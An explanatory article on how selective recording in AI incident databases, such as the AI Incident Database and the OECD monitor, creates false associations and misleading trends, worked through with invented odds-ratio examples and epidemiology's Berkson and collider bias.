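# False risk factors in AI incident data: how selective recording creates them and how to avoid them

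## What is an AI incident record, and what is read from it?

An AI incident database is a collection of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People compile these databases so that others can learn from the failures, and increasingly search them for patterns in which kinds of system fail, who uses them, and how badly they fail. A pattern can come from the failures themselves or from how failures get into the database. Statisticians studied the difficulty of telling these two sources apart in hospital records long before AI incident databases existed.

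Suppose an analyst sorts the entries of such a database by company and finds that the recorded failures are mostly minor at well-known companies, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, and more often severe at obscure ones. The well-known companies may be safer, because they test more or can afford better staff. Or reporters may watch them more closely, so that even a trivial lapse makes the news, while a failure at an obscure company has to hurt somebody badly before anyone writes about it. Both explanations predict the same entries, so an analyst who recommends the well-known companies as safer has chosen the first explanation without evidence.

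### The databases and their users

A *failure* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not anyone records it. A *recorded incident* is a failure that has entered a database, a register or an official report.

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. Its founder, McGregor, modelled it on aviation accident records and the public list of software vulnerabilities (*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, 2020). Each incident groups the reports about one event. Incident 3, for example, began with 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. By January 2026, the database held more than 5,000 reports and had reached over 400,000 users in the previous year, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026). The material comes mostly from the press. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts this with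 American aviation, where the law requires reports. It also states that readers should treat the entries as representative of "public incidents", not of all known ones.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor in which software groups news articles into events. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, a hazard being a harm that could have happened but did not. The size of such a collection depends heavily on what counts as one entry. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents since 2016. Adding two hand-curated databases brought the total to 9,001. The companies involved supply few of these reports themselves. The researchers could check 1,901 of the incidents against the companies' US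 securities filings, and fewer than 2% appeared there.

McGregor first had engineers and product managers in mind as users, but regulators and insurers have since joined them. TIME reports that researchers who use an AI tool to sort news reports of AI harm hope the tool will help policymakers spot trends. Insurers want to know what can go wrong and how often so they can price the risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) urge insurers to build a shared incident database from public and private data. Some already use the public data. *SONAR 2025* (2025), a report on emerging risks by the reinsurer Swiss Re, used the AI Incident Database to find that reported incidents grew by more than 60% from 2023 to 2024, and attributed a third of them to failures of the AI system.

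### Three uses of a record

These people use the same entries to learn from individual cases, to count cases, and to infer causes from features that occur together.

McGregor designed the database to help people learn from single cases. In one of the founding paper's examples, a social network plans to launch automatic translation. A risk officer searches for "translate" and finds that a system once turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", after which police arrested the user. The officer can now label machine translations as such. This lesson holds even if the case was atypical or many other mistranslations went unrecorded, because an error that happened once can happen again. But the officer needs detail, and the entries often contain little. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, for which the database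 listed the cause as "distributional bias". That label is enough to sort the case, but it would hardly help an engineer fix the chatbot.

Drawing conclusions from the number of cases requires a further assumption about the record. Swiss Re's 60% is correct for the database, but it applies to AI failures in general only if people recorded about the same share of failures from one year to the next. That share depends on how many failures went unrecorded.

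Some readers go further and infer causes from the records. They notice that two features, such as a high degree of autonomy and a serious outcome, appear together in the entries, and conclude that one leads to the other. This inference can easily be wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 336 public records about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and autonomy followed the type of disclosure behind each record. The paper still recommends the records as a source of ideas for safety tests, but warns against treating them as rates in actual deployment.

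People in aviation made this distinction decades ago. Pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States can send confidential reports of unsafe situations to a system that NASA administers. The FAA, the aviation regulator that funds the system, considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards but generally advises against using them to study distributions or trends. One of its reasons is that the decision to file a report may depend on how severe the event seemed. The same influence may affect the analyst's database. In aviation, it may occur even among trained professionals who get limited immunity from penalties as an incentive to report.

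### What a count is made of

Any number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failure rate per use × recording probability

The amount of use is how much people use the systems, measured in miles, conversations or decisions. The failure rate is the share of those uses that go wrong. The recording probability is the chance that a failure is recorded. A rise in any one of them raises the count of recorded failures, and a reader cannot tell from the count alone which one rose.

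*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which the three changed differently. It covers conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source directly reports how many such conversations took place or how many were harmful, so the researchers estimated both from user figures, OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI's figures on how often successive models gave undesired responses. They also searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries.

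| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (amount of use) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share that were harmful (failure rate) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | × 3 |

On these estimates, use tripled while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. For the count in the bottom row to triple as well, the probability that an incident was recorded must have risen by a factor of about 1.8. Someone who saw only that row would wrongly conclude that chatbots had become three times as dangerous.

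That last figure deserves little weight because it rests on two entries in one year and six in the next. The entries also mostly describe suicides and self-harm, which are much rarer than bad replies, so the figure may partly reflect how often a bad conversation ended in injury. The estimates of use and harm are also rough, since they extend one company's data to the whole market. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the weight went to a falling rate with rising use, and 32% was left unclassified. The direction of the trend is therefore only probable, but the example shows that a count and a failure rate can plausibly move in opposite directions.

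There are two ways around this problem. One is to divide the number of recorded incidents by the amount of use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which corrects for media interest in AI but not for how much people use it. The other way is to compare only periods in which the probability of recording an incident stayed constant, since a constant factor cancels. Mengesha and colleagues use this reasoning when they argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers. It works even if recording is poor, as it often is. *Incident reporting systems* describes a Canadian comparison in which a hospital reporting system contained only 15% of the incidents found in patients' charts.

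The same condition applies to comparisons between groups. If two companies are equally reliable and equally busy, but reporters cover half the failures at one and a twentieth at the other, the first will appear to fail ten times as often.

### Factors, odds ratios and the source population

The analyst's question concerns two features at once, the fame of the company and the severity of the failure. Statisticians set out such data in a two-by-two table, which sorts every case by two yes-or-no variables. With invented numbers, the analyst's table might look like this:

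| Recorded incidents | Severe | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known company | 20 | 180 |
| Lesser-known company | 40 | 60 |

A *factor* is a feature of a system, its deployment or its setting that someone examines as a possible cause of failure. Here the factor is the company's being well known. Comparing odds measures how strongly it is associated with severity. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. *What are the odds you will read this article?* illustrates this with a die, where the chance of throwing a six is one in six and the odds are one to five. In the table, the odds that a recorded failure is severe are 20 to 180 at well-known companies, or about 0.11, and 40 to 60 at the others, or about 0.67. The *odds ratio* is the first number divided by the second, about 0.17. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. This one is so far below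 1 that it looks like strong evidence that fame goes with mild failures.

Suppose that reporters caught every failure except 300 minor ones at the lesser-known companies. The last cell should then be 360 instead of 60. The odds at the lesser-known companies become 40 to 360, or 0.11, the same as at the well-known companies. The odds ratio is then exactly 1, so the missing failures account for the whole association.

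Even a complete list of failures would leave out most of what AI systems do. The *source population* consists of all the uses from which the failures under study arise, including the uses that went well. The source population matters because "when this company's systems fail, the harm is usually minor" and "this company's systems seldom do severe harm" are different claims. An analyst can check the first from the completed table, but checking the second also requires knowing how much people used each group's systems. If the well-known companies handled 20 million conversations and the others 2 million, the severe failures in the table amount to 1 per million conversations for the well-known companies and 20 per million for the others. If the amounts of use were swapped, the rates would be 10 and 2 per million, so the ranking would reverse even though the table stayed the same. An incident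 database can't show which ranking is right because it has no rows for conversations in which nothing happened.

### Confounding and collider bias

Two variables can be associated although neither affects the other. The familiar way for this to happen is *confounding*, in which they share a cause. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have also had more lessons. With arrows that run from cause to effect:

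shoe size ← age → reading ability

The remedy is to adjust for the common cause, which here is age. Among children of the same age, foot size is not correlated with reading ability, because age no longer varies.

The other way involves a *collider*, a variable that two or more others influence, so called because the arrows collide there. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* offers the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections occur independently of each other. Either may send a person to the clinic:

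ear infection → clinic visit ← throat infection

In the general population, people without an ear infection are as likely as anyone else to have a throat infection. Among the clinic's patients, they are more likely to have one, because they must have come for some reason other than an ear infection. The two conditions therefore appear to exclude each other, but only because the analysis is limited to people who attended the clinic. *Collider bias* is the distortion that arises when an analysis is limited to particular values of a collider. When the sample consists of hospital patients, it is called Berkson's bias.

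Holding a third variable fixed removes a misleading association if that variable is a common cause of the other two, but creates one where there was none if it is a common effect. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone which diagram applies, so they have to know something about what causes what.

Nor does collider bias require a deliberate step in the analysis. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* (the graphs are arrow diagrams like these) counts restricting the sample as a way of conditioning on a variable, on a par with entering it into a regression. Anyone who works from an incident database has restricted the sample to recorded failures before doing any calculation:

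fame of the company → recorded ← severity of the failure

If a company's fame and a failure's severity both make the failure more likely to enter the database, the recorded failures at obscure companies may be severe because the minor ones were left out. Whether there is any distortion, and how large it is, depends on how fame and severity combine to affect the chance that a failure is recorded.

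The same data may also be confounded. Companies that make chatbots for the public tend to become well known, and a chatbot's mistakes are usually less harmful than those of software that sets drug doses, so line of business influences both fame and severity. The analyst can deal with this by comparing companies within one line of business, provided the entries include it. This method does not work for selective recording, because every incident in the database was recorded and there are no unrecorded ones to compare with. Adding more recorded incidents would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

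## How can selective recording create an association between unrelated factors?

Two unrelated features will look related in a database of failures if their joint effect on the chance of recording differs from the product of their separate effects. Simple arithmetic proves this and gives the size and direction of the false association.

Imagine 10 million uses of AI systems, of which 1% fail whatever the features of the system. Factor A is that a well-known company runs the system, which is true of 20% of uses. Factor B is that the system acts without human approval, which is true of 10%. The two are independent, so systems that act without approval account for a tenth of the uses at well-known companies and a tenth of the uses elsewhere. Because neither factor affects the chance of failure, the 100,000 failures split in the same proportions:

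| All failures | Acts without approval | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known company | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Lesser-known company | 8,000 | 72,000 |

The odds ratio is (2,000 × 72,000) / (18,000 × 8,000) = 1. Multiplying along the diagonals gives the same number as dividing the odds in one group by the odds in the other. The counts below are all expected counts, so they have no random variation.

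### The odds ratio among recorded failures

Let n₁₁ be the number of failures with both factors, n₁₀ the number with only A, n₀₁ the number with only B and n₀₀ the number with neither. Let r₁₁, r₁₀, r₀₁ and r₀₀ be the recording probabilities of the same four groups. The database then holds n₁₁ × r₁₁ failures with both factors, and likewise for the other groups. IARC's *Selection bias and other miscellaneous biases* uses the same bookkeeping for medical studies that recruit some people more readily than others (IARC is the World Health Organization's cancer research agency). The odds ratio in the database is

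(n₁₁r₁₁ × n₀₀r₀₀) / (n₁₀r₁₀ × n₀₁r₀₁)

and collecting the n's and the r's gives

odds ratio among recorded failures = odds ratio among all failures × (r₁₁ × r₀₀) / (r₁₀ × r₀₁)

The last fraction is the *selection bias factor*. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a short proof of this identity, which epidemiologists had known for decades. The factor depends only on the recording probabilities, not on how common the two features are, and halving all four probabilities leaves it unchanged. A database that misses 99% of failures can give the right odds ratio if it misses the same share of failures for each combination of the two features.

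Now suppose that the records miss some kinds of failures more often than others. Reporters follow well-known companies and write up 20% of the failures there. Separately, public complaints about systems that act without approval reveal 20% of those systems' failures. Both routes miss a failure with both features with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36% of such failures enter the records, compared with 1% of failures with neither feature.

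| Recorded failures | Acts without approval | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known company | 720 | 3,600 |
| Lesser-known company | 1,600 | 720 |

The odds ratio is now (720 × 720) / (3,600 × 1,600) = 0.09, which matches the formula's result of (0.36 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.09. Most of the distortion comes from the bottom right cell, where only 720 of the 72,000 failures were recorded. Hardly anyone has a reason to notice when a cautious system at an obscure company fails, so the recorded failures from obscure companies tend to involve systems that acted on their own.

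The same numbers can produce the analyst's finding that failures are milder at famous companies. Let B stand for severe harm, so that a tenth of all failures are severe, both at well-known companies and at others. Among recorded failures, 720 of 4,320 (17%) are severe at well-known companies, compared with 1,600 of 2,320 (69%) at the others. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes such associations as properties of the sample rather than of the individuals in it. If an obscure company became famous, its failures would be no less severe, but more of the minor ones would be recorded.

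### The sign of the bias

Other patterns of recording give quite different results from the same 100,000 failures. Suppose a failure is recorded only if a reporter hears of it and an editor then thinks it worth printing. Reporters hear of every failure at well-known companies and one in ten elsewhere. Of the failures reporters hear of, editors print half of those in which the system acted without approval and one in ten of the rest. The database then holds 50% of the failures with both features (1,000), 10% of those with only A (1,800), 5% of those with only B (400) and 1% of those with neither (720), and the odds ratio is 1.

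Or suppose a regulator requires well-known companies to report failures of systems that act without approval, and the companies report a fifth of these failures. Every other failure has a 1% chance of becoming public. The counts are then 400, 180, 80 and 720, and the odds ratio is 20.

| How failures get recorded | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Odds ratio in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
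| Either feature is enough | 36% | 20% | 20% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Two hurdles, one for each feature | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1 |
| Only the combination matters | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20 |

To find the sign, compare each recording probability with that of failures that have neither feature:

r₁₁/r₀₀ compared with (r₁₀/r₀₀) × (r₀₁/r₀₀)

The bias is upward if the left side is larger, downward if it is smaller, and absent if the two sides are equal. With the two hurdles, fame multiplies the chance of recording by 10 and acting without approval multiplies it by 5. Together they multiply it by 50, which is 10 × 5, so there is no bias. Where either feature is enough, each multiplies the chance by 20, but together they multiply it by 36 rather than 400, so the bias is downward. Under the regulator's rule, neither feature alone changes the chance, but together they multiply it by 20, so the bias is upward.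 Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the rule for the direction of the bias for factors that are independent in the full population. They add that on the odds-ratio scale it also holds for factors that are already associated.

An arrow diagram cannot supply this information. All three rows of the table have the same diagram:

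well-known company → recorded ← acts without approval

The diagram shows that an association may appear, but its direction depends on how the causes combine. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) illustrates this with two independent causes of death. If either cause is enough to kill, the two are negatively associated among the dead, like the ear and throat infections among the clinic's patients. If it takes both causes to kill, people who died with one are more likely to have had the other, so the association is positive.

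Hernán and colleagues also show that two causes of a common effect must be associated in at least one of the groups defined by that effect, which here are the recorded and the unrecorded failures. When a failure must pass both hurdles to be recorded, the odds ratio among the unrecorded failures is 0.58. When either feature is enough, it is 0.99. The two features are then separate routes into the database, and a failure's chance of staying unrecorded is the product of its chances of being missed by each. Nearly all the distortion is therefore in the recorded failures, so the nearly unbiased odds ratio among the unrecorded ones is little help to someone who has only the records.

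### Which direction is more likely

If both features affect recording, the bias vanishes only when their effects on the probability of recording multiply exactly. Effects that do not interact by another statistical definition can still create bias. Jiang and Ding examine two such definitions. In one, the effects add in percentage points. In the other, the effects on the odds of recording multiply, as in a logistic regression (the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) without an interaction term. Jiang and Ding prove that the bias is downward in both cases if the two features push recording in the same direction. The following table keeps the probability of recording at 20% for failures with either feature alone and 1% for failures with neither, and varies only the probability for failures with both.

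| How the two effects combine | Recording probability with both | Odds ratio in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, either enough | 36% | 0.09 |
| Percentage points add | 39% | 0.10 |
| Odds multiply | 86% | 0.22 |
| All failures with both features recorded | 100% | 0.25 |
| Probabilities multiply | 400% (impossible) | 1 |

The odds ratio between the two factors in the records would be 0.22 even if a logistic regression fitted to the recording process showed no interaction, so an analyst who relied on that regression could miss the false association.

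Because the probability r₁₁ cannot exceed 1, the selection bias factor cannot exceed r₀₀ / (r₁₀ × r₀₁). In the fourth row, this limit is 0.01 / 0.04, or 0.25. Whenever r₁₀ × r₀₁ is larger than r₀₀, the bias must be downward, however likely failures with both features are to be recorded. Unremarkable AI failures probably have a very small chance of publicity, so this condition holds if each striking feature alone gives a failure a moderate chance. If all four probabilities are tiny, the bias can go in either direction.

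Nguyen and colleagues adapt an example that shows the role of r₀₀. Of 100 guests at a party, half eat tainted sandwiches and a tenth have the flu, independently of each other. If either one always causes a fever and nothing else does, every feverish guest who avoided the sandwiches has the flu, and the odds ratio between the two causes among feverish guests is 0. If a fifth of the guests with neither cause also have a fever, the odds ratio rises to 0.2. As a sample includes more people with neither cause, the absence of one cause becomes weaker evidence for the other, and the false association shrinks.

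These statements assume that both features raise the chance of recording. If one raises it and the other lowers it, the bias tends to be upward, although the direction still depends on the exact probabilities. Relabelling a factor also reverses the direction. In the example where either feature is enough, defining factor B as "needs human approval" would have changed the odds ratio from 0.09 to 11 with the same entries. Saying that a database is biased upward therefore means little without defining what counts as a factor's presence.

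Knowing the direction of the bias can be useful even when its size is unknown. Jiang and Ding discuss a study of sudden infant death in which mothers reported whether they had used antibiotics during pregnancy, and the odds ratio was 1.42. If antibiotic use and the child's death each made a family more likely to enter the study, and did not reinforce each other in doing so, selection lowered the odds ratio, so the true one is at least 1.42. By the same reasoning, selective recording couldn't produce a *positive* association between fame and acting without approval in a database where either feature was enough for recording. An analyst has to know how recording works to make this argument, and Jiang and Ding have no general result for features that both raise selection and reinforce each other.

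### The apparent risk of a single factor

So far the question has been whether two features go together. People also ask whether one feature makes failure more likely. If the amounts of use are known, they can divide recorded failures by uses, once for systems with the feature and once for systems without it. Since recorded failures per use are the failure rate times the recording probability,

apparent risk ratio = true risk ratio × (recording probability with the factor / recording probability without it)

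In the example where either feature is enough, well-known companies account for 2 million uses and 4,320 recorded failures, a rate of 0.216%. Other companies account for 8 million uses and 2,320 recorded failures, a rate of 0.029%. The well-known companies appear 7.4 times as likely to fail, although both groups actually fail at the same rate. The whole difference arises because 21.6% of failures are recorded at the well-known companies and only 2.9% elsewhere. Acting without approval appears to multiply the risk by 4.8 for the same reason.

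This distortion can occur even when the two factors show no false association with each other. With the two hurdles, the odds ratio between fame and acting without approval is correct, yet fame appears to multiply the risk of failure by 10 and acting without approval by 5. An analyst who has good reason to trust one kind of result from a database can't assume the other kind is also right.

The two errors can also point in opposite directions. In the database that includes failures with either feature, the well-known companies look worst on failures per use and best on the share of failures that are severe, so someone could use the same records to praise or condemn them.

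### Failure is a filter too

The derivation above began with failures. But analysts usually want to know about systems in use, and a use has to fail before anyone can record it as a failure. That makes failure another collider. Let m₁₁ be the number of *uses* with both factors, and f₁₁ the probability that such a use fails, with the same notation for the other groups. The expected number of recorded failures with both factors is m₁₁ × f₁₁ × r₁₁. Sorting the terms as before gives

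odds ratio in the records = (m₁₁ × m₀₀) / (m₁₀ × m₀₁) × (f₁₁ × f₀₀) / (f₁₀ × f₀₁) × (r₁₁ × r₀₀) / (r₁₀ × r₀₁)

The right side of the equation has three terms: the association between the factors in use, their interaction in causing failure, and the selection bias factor. In the invented population, the association in use is 1, and the failure probabilities cancel because they are all 1%. Only the selection bias factor, which comes from the recording, remains.

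Suppose instead that fame and acting without approval each add two percentage points to the chance of failure, so that it is 1% with neither, 3% with one and 5% with both. Among the failures, 10,000 then have both features, 54,000 have only A, 24,000 have only B and 72,000 have neither, which gives an odds ratio of 0.56. Even a register of every failure would show a negative association between the two features, although they are independent in use and both raise the risk. If either feature were enough to get a failure recorded, the odds ratio would fall further, to 0.56 × 0.09 = 0.05.

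Geneticists deliberately use this formula in *case-only* studies, which examine patients without a healthy comparison group to find out whether a gene changes the effect of an environmental factor. *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research* (Rundle, Bader and colleagues, 2022) describes one that tested whether variants of the NAT-2 gene alter the effect of smoking on bladder cancer. If the variants and smoking are independent in the population, the association in use is 1. If the study also picks patients without regard to either, the selection bias factor is 1. The odds ratio between gene and smoking among the patients then measures the remaining term, their interaction in causing the disease. It is above 1 if their combined effect is greater than the product of their separate effects, and below 1 if it is smaller. When the independence assumption holds, this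 design estimates the interaction more precisely than a study of the same patients with a comparison group.

Jiang and Ding note that this is the same identity that produces Berkson's bias among hospital patients. Geneticists want to measure the resulting association, but it is an error for someone asking whether two features go together in the population. The design works in genetics because inheritance gives a reason to believe that genes and exposures are independent. *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* gives the example of air pollution, which people do not directly control, so their genes are unlikely to influence their exposure to it. Rundle and colleagues argue that the independence assumption seldom holds for injuries, where the factors are often behaviours that vary with age or sex. The assumption looks no safer for AI systems, because a company's size plausibly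 affects which models it buys, how much freedom it gives them and how many people supervise them.

For AI incident records, all three terms of the formula are unknown. An odds ratio of 0.05 might mean that well-known companies seldom let systems act without approval, that the two features interact when they cause failures, or that recording is selective. We cannot tell from the odds ratio alone how much each of these contributes.

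Severity needs slightly different treatment, because a use that went well has no severity. Rundle and colleagues distinguish studies of characteristics that only cases have from the gene studies. Their example divides bladder tumours by whether they carry a mutation in a gene called p53, a division that doesn't apply to people without a tumour. The odds ratio between smoking and the mutation is then the odds ratio for smoking and tumours with the mutation, divided by the odds ratio for smoking and tumours without it. A value of 2 could come from odds ratios of 2 and 1, of 3 and 1.5, or of 1 and 0.5. In the last case, smoking would have no effect on tumours with the mutation and would protect against tumours without it.

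Likewise, a company could raise the share of its failures that are mild, without preventing any severe ones, by releasing a chatbot that makes minor, embarrassing mistakes every week.

### When the factors do not affect recording themselves

Reporters and database editors can create an association between two features even if they have no interest in either, by selecting incidents based on other things that are correlated with those features.

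Suppose that a database draws on the English-language press. Failures in English-speaking countries are more likely to enter it, and so are the failures of consumer products, which happen in front of more people. The analyst is studying two technical features, whether the system runs on an American model and whether it speaks aloud. Neither makes anyone more likely to report a failure. But companies in English-speaking countries more often use American models, and consumer products more often speak:

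American model ← English-speaking country → recorded ← consumer product → speaks aloud

Restricting the analysis to recorded failures creates an association between the country and the type of product, which in turn creates one between the model and the voice. Epidemiologists call this *M-bias* because the diagram forms an M when the two background causes are drawn at the top.

Hernán and colleagues define selection bias as bias from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure (the suspected cause) or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. They illustrate this with an imaginary study of whether physical activity prevents heart disease, conducted among firefighters in a world where it does not. People who enjoy physical activity are more active and more likely to become firefighters. Parents' social position also affects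 who becomes a firefighter and, through childhood diet, affects heart disease. Activity and heart disease are unrelated and unconfounded in the general population, but they are associated among firefighters. The definition also covers selection through dropout from a drug trial, volunteering for a survey, or being healthy enough to stay in a factory job, all of which can produce the same structure.

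The definition has to be slightly wider when an analyst filters data more than once. Hernán and colleagues point out in an appendix that two variables can be independent among firefighters but become associated when the analyst then divides the firefighters by another characteristic, even one that the exposure does not influence. An analyst who keeps only the database entries with a detailed description adds a second selection to the one that produced the database, and has to consider both together.

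Indirect selection usually creates a much weaker false association than direct selection. Suppose that half of the same 100,000 failures occur in English-speaking countries and, independently, half occur in consumer products. In English-speaking countries, 30% of the systems run on an American model, compared with 10% elsewhere. Among consumer products, 15% speak aloud, compared with 5% of other products. The overall shares are therefore still 20% and 10%. Suppose also that these background causes have the same strong effects on recording as before, so that 36% of failures with both causes are recorded, 20% of those with only one, and 1% of those with neither. In the records, the odds ratio between American model and speech is 0.94. It would have been 0.09 if the two features had affected recording directly.

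The effect is diluted because an American model is only a weak sign that a failure came from an English-speaking country. Three quarters of the failures with an American model come from those countries, but so do 44% of the others. Averaged over the background causes, the recording probability is 28% for failures with both features and 18% for failures with neither, a far narrower range than the 36% to 1% across combinations of the background causes. Even if each feature were nineteen times as common where its background cause was present (38% against 2%, and 19% against 1%), the odds ratio would only fall to 0.85.

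Published calculations support this. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that M-bias typically shifts a result by less than 5%, and by 10% to 25% when the causes interact or are very common. The paper places M-bias at the low end of a scale of collider bias. At the high end, exposure and outcome both affect selection directly, and the bias can distort a result about as much as confounding does.

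In a mixed case, one feature affects recording directly, while the other is linked to recording only because the two share a cause. IARC gives an example where an exposure and an unrelated risk factor each double the chance of joining a study, and the risk factor also doubles the risk of disease. The exposure then appears to have a relative risk of 1.02, although the true value is 1. *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, which simulated this arrangement for prostate cancer, found substantial bias only when all three effects were strong. Banack and colleagues calculate that if the shared cause quadruples both the chance of selection and the risk of the outcome, the bias could reach a factor of 5.2 at most.

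An analyst therefore has more reason to worry about features that reporters notice, such as a famous name or a death, than about technical details that no news reader would ask about. Indirect selection is also easier to deal with, because the analyst can sometimes see the background cause. For example, if the analyst looks only at recorded failures from English-speaking countries, the use of an American model is no longer related to the chance of recording, and the false association disappears. Hernán and colleagues likewise recommend comparing the firefighters within levels of parental social position. As with confounding, this works only if the entries include the background cause.

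### When no bias arises

Selective recording doesn't change the odds ratio between two factors if only one of them affects the probability of being recorded. Suppose that reporters consider only severity, so that 20% of severe failures and 1% of minor ones enter the database, whichever company is involved. The database then contains 400 severe and 180 minor failures at well-known companies, and 1,600 severe and 720 minor ones elsewhere. In both groups, 69% of the recorded failures are severe. The true share is 10% in both groups, so the database greatly overstates how common severe failures are but correctly shows no association between severity and how well known the company is.

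This protection applies to the odds ratio but not to a comparison of percentages, so readers who compare percentages in an incident database can still be misled. Suppose 20% of failures at well-known companies were truly severe, compared with 10% elsewhere. The same reporting would make those shares 83% and 69% in the records. The ratio between the percentages would shrink from 2 to 1.2, while the odds ratio would stay at 2.25.

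Selective recording also creates no association between unrelated factors when both affect the chance that a failure is recorded and their effects multiply. This can happen when one factor affects only whether someone learns of a failure and the other affects only whether that person reports it. The effects no longer multiply if failures can also enter the database another way, or if one factor affects both steps in a way that depends on the other factor.

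In practice, a failure has to pass several such steps to be recorded. Someone has to notice it and recognise AI as the cause, a reporter or official has to write about it, and an editor has to accept the entry. If each step acts only on the failures that passed the previous one, the recording probability is the product of the probabilities of passing each step, and the selection bias factor is the product of the factors for each step. A step that every failure is equally likely to pass contributes a factor of 1, however many failures it drops. Bias from one step carries through to the next, so a careful editor who accepts every valid submission leaves the bias in the submissions unchanged.

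## Has the bias been found in real hospital data?

Berkson's bias was first shown in calculations about hypothetical patients, and nobody looked for it in real ones for more than thirty years. Studies since then have found signs of it in both directions. It is still unclear how often the bias distorts medical research, because the most direct test included only a few patients and some common kinds of hospital study are largely unaffected.

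### Berkson's calculation

Joseph Berkson led the statistics division of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), he showed that comparing groups of hospital patients can find a link between two diseases where none exists. His example was gallbladder disease and diabetes. Some doctors at the time thought the two were related and removed the gallbladder to treat diabetes. The comparison he examined counts how many of a hospital's diabetic patients also have gallbladder disease, then does the same for patients with an unrelated complaint, such as refractive errors (eyesight that needs glasses).

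Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* recounts an example with an imaginary population in which 1% of people have diabetes and 3% have gallbladder disease, and neither condition makes the other more likely. Suppose there are 10 million such people, and 10% of them have refractive errors, which are unrelated to the other two conditions. Suppose also that diabetes brings a person to hospital with a probability of 5%, gallbladder disease with 15% and refractive errors with 20%, and that each condition acts separately.

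| | People | Chance of admission | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, with gallbladder disease | 3,000 | 20.9% | 626 |
| Diabetes, without gallbladder disease | 97,000 | 6.9% | 6,693 |
| Refractive errors, with gallbladder disease | 29,700 | 32% | 9,504 |
| Refractive errors, without gallbladder disease | 960,300 | 20% | 192,060 |

The rows for refractive errors leave out diabetics. Someone with refractive errors and gallbladder disease has a 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 probability of staying out of hospital, so their chance of admission is 32%. For a diabetic with gallbladder disease but no refractive errors, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or 19%. A tenth of the diabetics also have refractive errors, which raises their chance to 35%, so the average for all diabetics with gallbladder disease is 20.9%.

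In the population, 3% of diabetics and 3% of people with refractive errors have gallbladder disease. In the hospital, the shares are 8.6% and 4.7%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.9. A surgeon who saw these hospital figures would wrongly conclude that diabetics are especially prone to gallbladder disease. Diabetes alone seldom brings anyone to this hospital, so gallbladder disease triples a diabetic's chance of being in the hospital. Refractive errors already bring in one in five of the people who have them, and gallbladder disease multiplies that chance by only 1.6. Dividing 3.0 by 1.6 gives the false odds ratio of 1.9.

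Berkson contrasted this kind of table with a laboratory experiment. An experimenter divides the animals into groups, then waits for the effect. In a hospital, the effects have already happened when the investigator starts to count. Both procedures produce a table with four cells, and the same statistical tests apply to both, so a reader can't tell from the table alone that it came from a hospital.

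### The choice of comparison group

The direction of the error depends on whom the investigator compares the diabetics with. Suppose that the three conditions are the only reasons for going to this hospital. The same 7,319 diabetic patients then give three different answers:

| Diabetic patients compared with | Share with gallbladder disease in the comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients with refractive errors | 4.7% | 1.9 |
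| All hospital patients without diabetes | 20.5% | 0.36 |
| People without diabetes in the general population | 3% | 3.0 |

When patients with diabetes are compared with all the other patients, diabetes seems to protect against gallbladder disease, just as ear and throat infections seemed to exclude each other among patients at the ear, nose and throat clinic. Downey works through a simplified version in which people with neither condition also have a 1% chance of admission, and gets an odds ratio of 0.39.

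*An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* (1986) derives the direction of the bias algebraically. When the patients with the disease come from a hospital, the odds ratio is too high if the comparison group comes from the community and too low if it consists of hospital patients without the disease. If the comparison group consists of patients with one particular other disease, the odds ratio can be too high or too low.

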